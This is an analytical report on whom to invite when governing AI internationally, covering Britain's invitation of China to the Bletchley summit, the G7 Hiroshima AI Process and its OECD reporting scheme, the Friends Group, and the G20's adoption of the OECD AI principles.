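# Inclusive meetings or like-minded clubs: whom to invite when governing AI internationally

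## What the choice between inclusive meetings and like-minded clubs involves

Governments cooperate on governing AI through summits, declarations, codes of conduct for companies, treaties, and standing bodies that study the technology or write rules for it. Whoever calls a meeting has to decide which governments to invite. Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, makes its AI rules without China, and China is not part of most of the AI processes of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies.

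Britain faces the choice again in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit that November, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His principles concern human control, transparency, independent verification and wider benefits, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the presidency's aim as a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition can go ahead without the United States or China, while a compact signed by the whole G20 needs both.

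### Why the guest list matters more for AI

Excluding a country from a meeting on AI can matter more than it would at many other international meetings, because that country may build a large part of the technology under discussion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. The United States had 50 of them and China 30. South Korea came third with 5, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. These figures are only a rough guide to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Notable" also covers models that researchers cite often, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both.

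Computing power is distributed more unevenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

How much a host loses by leaving China out depends on which of the two measures is used. On the Stanford count, the G7 countries released roughly 53 of the 95 models, and adding China brings the figure to 83. On the compute estimate, the United States alone has 72% of the compute, and China adds only ten points. So an official who worries most about the largest training runs can accept China's absence more easily than one who worries about how many organisations can build a capable model.

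Neither official can treat the matter as domestic. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that only a handful of countries develop the advanced systems, but access to many of them is hard to keep within borders. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, analysts said both leaders feared autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

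The same two governments are rivals in AI. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", TAG24 reports, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI product. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails, the Associated Press reports. A host who invites both governments is asking them to discuss limits on a technology in which each is trying to beat the other.

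### The terms of the argument

An inclusive format is a meeting or body open to states of any political system or alignment, including rivals. A like-minded club admits only states that share certain values, alliances or regulatory aims. Supporters of the two mostly disagree about how far a host should narrow participation to get deeper cooperation.

Breadth is how many states take part in an agreement and how much of the world's AI development they account for. Depth is how differently members act because of the agreement. A pledge to do what every signatory already does has no depth, however strict its wording.

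Depth is hard to observe because nobody sees what a government would have done without an agreement. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) An outside reader can't tell whether both armed forces already worked this way, in which case the agreement changed nothing, or one of them had been planning to hand such decisions to machines, in which case it might have changed a great deal.

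A body has legitimacy when others accept its right to make rules. One source of legitimacy is who takes part, which political scientists call input. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for countries at different stages of development to have a substantive part in setting the agenda, negotiating rules and drafting standards. This is a demanding test, since attendance alone would not meet it. The other source is what the body achieves, called output. A small group that prevented a serious accident might win acceptance from states that had no say in its rules.

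*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes the summits that began at Bletchley as facing a tension between broad participation and keeping the group small enough to reach concrete outcomes.

Many of the hosts are middle powers, states such as Britain, Japan, South Korea or Canada that have diplomatic weight but lack the AI capacity of the United States or China. According to The National, Britain cannot compete with either country in compute or number of developers. A middle power therefore brings little frontier AI of its own to an agreement. Its influence comes largely from convening others, so the guest list is one of the few things it controls.

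### Size, shared values and frontier capacity

International meetings on AI can differ independently in three ways: how many states attend, whether those states share values, and whether they include the states that build frontier AI. People who argue over "inclusive" AI diplomacy tend to confuse the three.

The talks between the United States and China are the smallest possible negotiation, but the two countries are not like-minded. Together they account for about 80 of the 95 notable models on the Stanford count. At their September 2026 summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It remained unclear what would count as an incident. By November Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release,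 but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks fall outside the standard definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states on general principles, which Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the political scientist John Ruggie.

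The Bletchley summit was much larger but still far from universal. Twenty-eight nations, including China, agreed there to commission an expert report on the state of the science. About seven times as many states (193) adopted the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency.

Even near-universal membership does not guarantee that the main AI developers will take part. The United States, the largest of them, was outside UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in July 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that as of March 2024 it had not adopted the recommendation, the text with the most adherents. A group of middle powers would also lack the main developers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help such states work together. They may well share values, but Britain, France, Canada and South Korea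 together had only 8 of the 95 notable models.

A host can also choose guests by capacity rather than shared values. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* suggests a core group based on criteria such as national AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. Its tentative list of sixteen members includes China and the United Arab Emirates, and the criteria it names do not mention political systems. Choosing by capability still requires judgment, and according to the paper, deciding who counts as "AI-leading" is not straightforward. Its list includes Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, none of which had a notable model in 2025 on the Stanford count.

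### A map of fifteen AI bodies and texts

One attempt to put entry rules and aims on a common scale comes from Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their purpose was to place a new organisation that China has proposed among the existing ones. They coded fifteen bodies and texts from public documents. For each they recorded the entry rule, a breadth score from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (open to every state), and an index of what the founding text emphasises:

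orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much emphasis the coders saw. A negative result means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The EU's AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible value, which requires a 1 on both rights and safety and a 0 on the other three terms.

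The scale has three positive terms and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. Zero is therefore not quite neutral. Scores in the middle are also ambiguous. A score of −1.0 could describe a text about safety alone, or one that gives equal weight to safety, rights and openness.

| Body or text | Entry rule | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
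| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | regional | 0.33 | −2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | club | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| Bletchley summit | club | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | open to all states | 1.00 | 0.0 |

(BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia.)

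Guey and colleagues conclude that bodies which screen members for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to all are more willing to stress sovereignty and development. Their scores give this some support. All four bodies with a values test have negative scores, and all four that are open to any state score zero or above.

Four more cases score below zero without a values test: the EU AI Act, the OECD AI Principles, the Bletchley summit and the Seoul summit that followed it. The OECD principles are a debatable case, since the paper classifies them as selecting on capability but elsewhere groups them with texts that tie AI to human rights and democracy. A bigger problem is that Western governments or institutions lead all eight cases that score below zero, with South Korea as co-host of one, and no other government in the sample runs a body with a values test. The data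 therefore cannot show whether the test itself pushes a body towards rights and safety, or whether the governments that like such tests would have written the same texts anyway. The paper also chose its fifteen cases from more than a hundred bodies so that each major bloc would appear, so some of the contrast between blocs may come from the selection.

The breadth scores are better read as a rough ranking of how open each meeting or organization is than as shares of the world's states. Bletchley gets 0.60 with 28 countries, while the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, both get 0.33, although the African Union has 55 members and ASEAN has eleven. The scores also don't reflect whether the builders of frontier AI are present.

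All of this coding reflects one team's judgement. Guey and colleagues say reasonable readers might score individual cases differently, and they did not formally test whether independent coders would agree. They have released the dataset so that others can check it.

Bletchley is hard to classify as either format. The paper labels Bletchley, Seoul and BRICS as clubs in its results, although "club" is not among the four entry rules in its method section, and its discussion places Bletchley with the "Western and like-minded bodies". But China attended. If Bletchley counts instead as inclusive, then a meeting that included China produced a text with the same orientation score, −1.0, as the network of AI safety institutes, which applies a values test. A single summit can't establish a rule, but it is a counterexample to the idea that only a like-minded club can agree on a text that puts safety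 first.

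## How China came to be invited to Bletchley

Britain first presented its AI summit as a meeting of friendly countries. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promoted the plan on a visit to Washington in June 2023. The government's announcement cited the G7, whose members had backed a shared approach to AI at their Hiroshima summit the month before. Sunak's office said only that it would invite "like-minded" countries, and The Independent took this to mean that China would probably be left out.

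### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

Some of the first pressure to invite China came from Sunak's own party. In June senior Conservative MPs urged him to do so, among them Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee. On 4 July a committee of MPs asked Sunak whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has China and Russia as members. He answered that an equivalent body for AI was a long way off and that "in the first instance" it made sense to talk with like-minded countries, according to The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*. The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) shows that he was still facing calls to invite China two weeks later.

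By August the government had shifted towards inviting China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which cited Japanese and British government sources as saying that Britain was keen to invite China. Ministers later justified the change by citing China's importance in AI, but this doesn't explain the timing, because China had been just as important in June. Diplomacy may explain some of it. James Cleverly visited China at the end of August, the first foreign secretary to do so in five years. Cui Hongjian, of the China Institute of International Studies, told Global Times that an invitation could help Britain ease relations with Beijing.

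Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, just after news broke that police had arrested a researcher in the British parliament in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation. Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, reported that British officials were still discussing with China how it would take part. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times much the same a few days later. The day before Cleverly spoke, the state-run China Daily (2023) had already complained that Britain wanted China there only "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines.

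Reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded. He avoided the question, called China an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public. So the government had stopped requiring countries at the summit to be like-minded, but had not claimed that China was.

The programme that Britain published on 16 October made it easy to admit China for only one day and still say that China had attended the summit. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day would have an opening plenary and roundtables for all delegates. On the second, Sunak would gather "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts.

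China also had reasons to hesitate. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The next day President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes such barriers. China had accepted the invitation, but Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) judged that China seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

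Sunak defended the invitation in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Inviting China might not have been easy, he said, but "it was the right thing to do". He then told reporters that he couldn't be completely certain China would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). Dowden said that ministers expected China to attend but would have to wait and see.

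### The objections

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him that same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that, given China's record on international law, no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She also thought Beijing wanted different things from AI, and *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her as writing that the Chinese government saw it as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Her precedent was Dowden's own decision in 2020, when he was digital secretary, to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks.

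The Huawei comparison is the weaker part of the letter. Huawei's equipment would have sat inside British infrastructure for years, while a delegate at a roundtable learns only what the other participants are willing to say. The comparison is stronger for sessions on sensitive subjects, and the second day would include one. Her point about compliance is harder to dismiss, though it matters more for a binding treaty than for a declaration of shared concern.

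Other Conservatives already disliked the government's China policy and saw the summit invitation as another example of it. Some backbenchers wanted the government to classify China formally as a "threat", according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, but Sunak would go no further than "epoch-defining challenge". The party was split, however, since Ellwood and his colleagues had asked for China to be invited.

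Nikkei reported that Japan told Britain it would not support inviting China, because it was too early to bring China into top-level discussions before the G7 had reached some consensus of its own. Japan mentioned alternatives, including a summit for G7 leaders alone. This resembles what theorists call staged admission, in which a small group settles the rules first and lets others in once they accept them. Unlike Truss's objections, Japan's would lapse once the G7 had agreed on something. The G7 announced its code of conduct for AI companies on 30 October, two days before the summit opened.

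The evidence for Japan's position is second-hand. The Global Times added a hostile interpretation from Cui, who said that Japan wanted to be the only Asian country with a voice on the subject. But Huw Roberts also named Japan among the opponents of inviting China, in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of short commentaries from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Japan still took part in the summit, and the final declaration lists both Japan and China.

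The American position is harder to establish. China Daily blamed "the objection of Washington" for the limits on China's role. Asia Financial's *China Joins US, EU in Vow to Tackle 'Catastrophic' AI Harm Risk* quotes the American ambassador in London, Jane Hartley, as saying on the eve of the summit, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US." Her remark made clear that Washington wanted no responsibility for the decision, but it was not an objection. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo both came to Bletchley, so even if American officials privately pressed Britain to limit China's role, they did not make their own attendance depend on China's absence.

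### The reasons for inviting China

The fullest argument for inviting China was made before the invitation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small workshop, without government involvement, on what the summit could achieve. Garfinkel and Heim set out the ideas raised there in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* and stressed that the participants had not reached a consensus.

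Several participants thought the summit might be a rare chance to bring China into useful talks. The OECD, the G7 and any meeting called by the United States would probably exclude China by default. The United Nations would include it, but the organization's structure might make progress difficult. Yet global governance of AI would probably fail eventually without China, because a major AI power with weak safety policies could endanger every other state. Export controls on chips would probably only delay the point at which China could build dangerous models.

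This part of the argument holds up well because it doesn't depend on trusting China. Truss's doubt that China would keep its promises is compatible with the workshop's concern that no working forum existed in which anyone could ask China for promises. Roberts thought another meeting of like-minded countries would have added less, because they were already making progress on AI in the G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. He also thought that measures on the most dangerous systems would not work without China. If Western developers stopped their models from helping people to make biological weapons, for example, somebody could use a Chinese model instead.

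Some workshop participants also thought that Chinese policy on advanced AI was still flexible and that Beijing would be more likely to accept a framework it had helped to create. Inviting China to a later summit might therefore achieve much less. The evidence for this argument is more mixed, because Xi had announced his own governance initiative two weeks before Bletchley opened. The flexible period may already have been ending, or Beijing may always have intended to have its own framework, whether or not it helped to write another.

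One participant opposed the invitation, arguing that Chinese participation could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim listed the possible drawbacks: other guests might lose enthusiasm, participants might disagree more, and discussion of some subjects might be less frank with Chinese officials in the room. They suggested that side meetings for smaller groups would partly solve this, and Britain ended up with a very similar arrangement.

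British ministers made a simpler case. Cleverly said that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Dowden told the Financial Times that multilateralism could not be meaningful without engaging China. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told UKTN (2023) that China's absence would have worried him more than its presence.

Britain also stood to gain from China's attendance. Chatham House pointed out that Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI governance and that several G7 leaders were apparently going to stay away. A Chinese delegation would make the event more significant and help Britain assert its role. This motive suggests that a host may value a rival's attendance for reasons unrelated to what the rival will agree to, though it doesn't weaken the safety argument.

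Camrose said in an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister* that Britain would discuss safety with China at the summit, but would share advances in the technology itself only with its allies. He thought it would be unsafe for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another. On the second day, though, Britain and its allies held a session about safety testing without China.

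### Which sessions China joined

Bletchley was a layered meeting, with some sessions open to all guests and others kept for allies. On the first day, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that there were "some sessions where we have like-minded countries working together" and that it might not be appropriate for China to attend them.

| Session | Governments taking part | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November: plenary and roundtables | All guests | Attended and spoke |
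| 2 November: Sunak's small group on priorities for the next five years | United States, EU, France, Germany, Italy and Australia; Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video | Not on Britain's list |
| 2 November: safety testing, with ten AI companies | Ten countries and the EU | Not a participant |
| 2 November: ministers' roundtables | The official summaries do not name them | Probably attended |

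On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Raimondo at the opening plenary. He told delegates that China was ready to work more closely with others on AI safety.

The confusion arose on the second day, when Wu appeared at none of the public events and was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Britain described Sunak's meeting as one of like-minded representatives and did not list China among them. A journalist asked Sunak at his news conference why he had excluded China from the final day, and he did not answer directly. It looked as though China had been invited for only one day after all.

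A day later, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had in fact attended a top-level ministerial meeting on 2 November. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported the statement and noted that a British government spokesperson would not comment on individual countries' participation. The ministry had an obvious interest in showing that Britain had not snubbed its delegate. But in a commentary the following week, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray (2023) also placed Wu in closed government meetings that day. They added that nobody had acknowledged this publicly at the time. China was probably at Bletchley on both days, but attended only closed meetings on the second.

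It is less certain which closed meeting Wu joined. Reuters connected the Chinese statement with the meeting Sunak chaired, but ministers were meeting in parallel, and Wu may have been with them instead. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three roundtables that day, led by Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly. A vice minister would fit better at one of these than in Sunak's group, which included the American vice president and the president of the European Commission. Donelan's roundtable also dealt with nominating national experts to the planned report on the science of AI, a project China had joined. Placing Wu at a roundtable is an inference from the programme and could be wrong.

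The testing session is the best documented of the closed meetings, since the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names everyone who endorsed the session's outcome. The endorsers were the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and ten companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and none was Chinese.

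Its subject helps to explain the smaller list. The participants agreed to work together on testing new models, before and after release, for dangers that included risks to national security. A government that tests a model for such dangers may learn how to do harm with it, and will be reluctant to show its results to a rival. The statement says that governments would cooperate with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", so partners had to be both like-minded and capable. Britain therefore did not quite follow Camrose's line between safety and innovation. China could join general discussion of safety, but the allies kept the practical work of testing models to themselves.

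### What the invitation secured

The main result was a joint text, the Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, which some press reports counted as 29 countries. Eighteen of the 28 were outside the testing group: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

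"Like-minded" only loosely describes how the countries on that list were chosen. Ireland, Switzerland and the Netherlands were missing from the inner group, although the EU represented its members there, and nobody would say their values were too far from Britain's. Most EU countries never received their own invitation. By early September Britain had invited only six of the 27, according to UKTN. Capacity, diplomatic weight and the wish for a small meeting evidently mattered too.

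China signed the declaration alongside the United States and the EU, which Reuters called a first for Western efforts to manage the safe development of AI. The declaration committed its signatories to little, but in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced that every country had also committed to nominate experts to the science report. In the same speech he credited the testing agreement to "like-minded governments and AI companies", so the phrase used before the summer was still in use.

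At the end of the summit, Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". China did sign the Declaration, which proved the second group wrong but could not disprove Truss's prediction that China would ignore what it signed. A year later, Carnegie Endowment (2024) still considered the invitation politically difficult but correct.

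The invitation did little to change relations between the two largest AI powers. The United States kept its chip controls in place, and Wu alluded to them in his speech when he said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) that it would be a mistake to see the two countries as coming together on AI. He described American policy towards China, particularly on AI, as close to economic war. He also said American diplomats complained that China subordinated issues of common interest, such as climate and space debris, to its wider rivalry with the United States.

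Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, even though relations between them were bad. In his view, a summit can be useful without improving the overall relationship, as one channel alongside the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

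China also stayed outside the testing agreement, the most practical result of the two days. A UK Government summary says that only "a number of countries" agreed to it. Reuters reported that China did not back the proposal and that its science ministry declined to say why, which makes it sound as if China refused. But Dowden's remark about like-minded sessions suggests that Britain may never have asked. Unless Britain made a real offer and China turned it down, the summit doesn't show whether Beijing would have agreed in 2023 to let governments test China's models.

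## How the G7, the OECD and similar clubs make AI rules

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, before Britain announced its summit, and the process is still running. Japan reportedly wanted the G7 to agree on something before anyone invited China. The process shows how a like-minded club makes rules for AI. Seven governments wrote a text, the OECD built a system for companies to report on how they apply it, and dozens of other countries have since declared their support.

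### From mandate to code of conduct

The G7 leaders set up the process in the communiqué of their Hiroshima summit. They told their ministers to form a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders also tied membership to democratic values, would help. Possible topics included copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation. The communiqué's digital passages, in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), tie the governance of AI to "our shared democratic values" and say the leaders want to counter "the influence of authoritarian approaches". The leaders required members to share these values but accepted that their policies might differ.

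OECD staff then collected the members' views on the risks and opportunities of generative AI in a report, which ministers welcomed in September. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) endorsed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the code.

The two texts overlap almost completely. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses the eleven principles as headings and adds detail under each. The first action asks developers to test their systems at several points, particularly before release. The dangers to look for include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Other actions ask developers to:

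- publish a report on every significant new release
- share information about incidents with other developers and with governments
- protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work
- help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks

Some of the code has little to do with safety. One of its actions is for developers to give priority to problems such as climate change, health and education.

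The code is "voluntary guidance", and many of its requests are qualified by phrases such as "where appropriate". Each jurisdiction can implement the actions in its own way. The governments themselves promised little beyond proposing ways to monitor whether companies followed the code. Natorski argues that even where companies and civil society take part, states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and implementing voluntary commitments on AI. This fits the drafting of the Hiroshima texts well but their implementation less well, because each company decides for itself whether to follow the code.

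On 1 December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) completed the package. They extended the principles to everyone who builds or uses AI, and added a twelfth, on responsible use, and some joint projects. They said the result "shows that democracies can act quickly". Seven months is quick for an international text, but no member had to change its laws, and the ministers left the question of monitoring for the following year.

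### What companies report, and what happens if they don't

Italy made adopting the code a priority of its 2024 G7 presidency. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, and the OECD opened it to everyone in February 2025, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* describes.

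An organisation answers questions on how it identifies risks, tests its systems, secures them and informs the public. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name but does not verify them. It warns readers that listing an organisation does not mean that it endorses the organisation's practices or certifies compliance with the code. Organisations may update their reports every year.

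By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, since 16 of the 25 that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026.

| Country of the reporting organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
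| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| All countries outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The number of new reports from France equals the total increase. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in Paris that May. A country holding the presidency can evidently recruit companies at home, although this didn't happen in Italy, which has no reports in either year. Britain has none either, though Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would presumably be covered by a report from its American parent.

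The new version also changed who reports. The OECD (2026) designed it to attract small and medium-sized firms and organisations that use AI without developing models. The 2026 reporters include the company that runs the Paris metro, and a Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. Neither is among the "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems" for which the code was written, so the rise from 25 to 35 is a poor measure of participation by frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere all reported in 2026. Google probably did too, because one American entry in each year lacks a name and *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the American non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists Google among the first companies to report. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers do not appear.

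The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first twenty organisations' reports. Makers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Larger technology firms focused more on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but watermarks and similar tools were mostly pilot projects at the larger firms. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts.

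It is hard to tell from this how much the code changed what companies do. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is some evidence of an effect, though the companies are judging themselves. In other cases, a company's report describes something it was already doing. Anthropic uses its report to describe how it applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026). It first published that policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 published the code.

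The published rules set no penalty for a company that does not report, even if it pledged to. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to report with the new questionnaire. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a report from that year under their names. Those without one included Amazon and SoftBank, which had both reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI. Some may be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and its September date was only a cut-off for its next analysis.

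Bad publicity might replace a penalty, but the framework reveals little that could prompt it. The OECD admits that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. Participants strongly objected to any ranking because it could punish companies for honesty and discourage them from taking part. This worry is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, since a frank company can always leave. But without a ranking, outsiders mostly learn which companies have reported, and there is no sign that Meta or xAI has suffered for not reporting.

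Opinions of the scheme vary with what people wanted from it. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, in the French trade press, called the first year's results modest. CAIDP welcomed the reports but told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. Business groups like the scheme better. In October 2026, Japanese and American business leaders asked their governments to promote risk management based on the Hiroshima Process, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation*. They wanted the two countries' governance to be compatible, and a common voluntary code is an easy way to achieve some of that compatibility.

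### The Friends Group

Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Japan launched the group at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024 with about fifty countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports 66 members in March 2026, and 38 companies and other organisations in a parallel Partners Community.

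Shared values decided who wrote the G7 process's rules, but they matter much less for who may support those rules through the Friends Group. This complicates the view of Guey and colleagues that the process screens its members for shared values. The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without political parties, joined the group at the start and announced it with pride, according to The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024). Vietnam, a one-party state, followed in December 2024, according to the Japanese ministry's *News & Updates*. At the March 2026 meeting, Cambodia's minister gave one of the two ministerial keynotes, and Laos, another one-party state, also sent a minister.

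Governments that the G7 would never have invited to the drafting now support a text that asks developers to respect human rights and democracy, which could be called a success. But joining requires very little of them. Members support the "spirit" of the process, and everything in the group's 2026 action plan is voluntary. Thailand is helping to run a workshop on the OECD's AI principles, Singapore is comparing the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's own guide to AI governance, and the World Bank and Japan are offering courses on building AI skills and infrastructure. For a country with few AI companies, the training and the contact with large developers may be the main attraction.

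Attendance also suggests that the commitment is light. Only 34 of the 66 members came to Tokyo in March 2026, and Japan was the only G7 country represented by a minister. The group has not brought in many companies either. Organisations based outside the G7 filed five reports in 2025 and five in 2026, while the Friends Group kept growing.

### How the OECD principles reached China and Russia

The Hiroshima texts build on the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which spread much faster. The OECD first convened more than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and proposed a draft, which government delegates negotiated. The OECD's council adopted the result on 22 May 2019 as a recommendation, which carries political weight but isn't legally binding. All 36 members and six other countries, including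 Argentina and Brazil, supported it.

The recommendation has two sections. The first sets out five principles for anyone who develops or operates AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
- It should be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results.
- It should be robust, secure and safe.
- Those who develop or operate it should be accountable.

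The second section advises governments on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

Japan held the G20 presidency that year. Less than three weeks after the OECD vote, the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba and attached to their statement AI principles that reproduced the OECD's text. The G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of June. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were the only G20 countries that had not been party to the OECD recommendation. All six accepted the principles, including the one on "democratic values".

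The G20 could adopt the OECD's principles easily because it didn't have to negotiate a new text, and most of its members had already agreed to this one elsewhere. It also helped that Japan, which belonged to both groups, controlled the agenda, and that the principles were general enough for a government to accept without changing anything at home. Even so, the G20 was slightly more cautious than the OECD. It "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the advice to governments, the section that would have affected their own policies.

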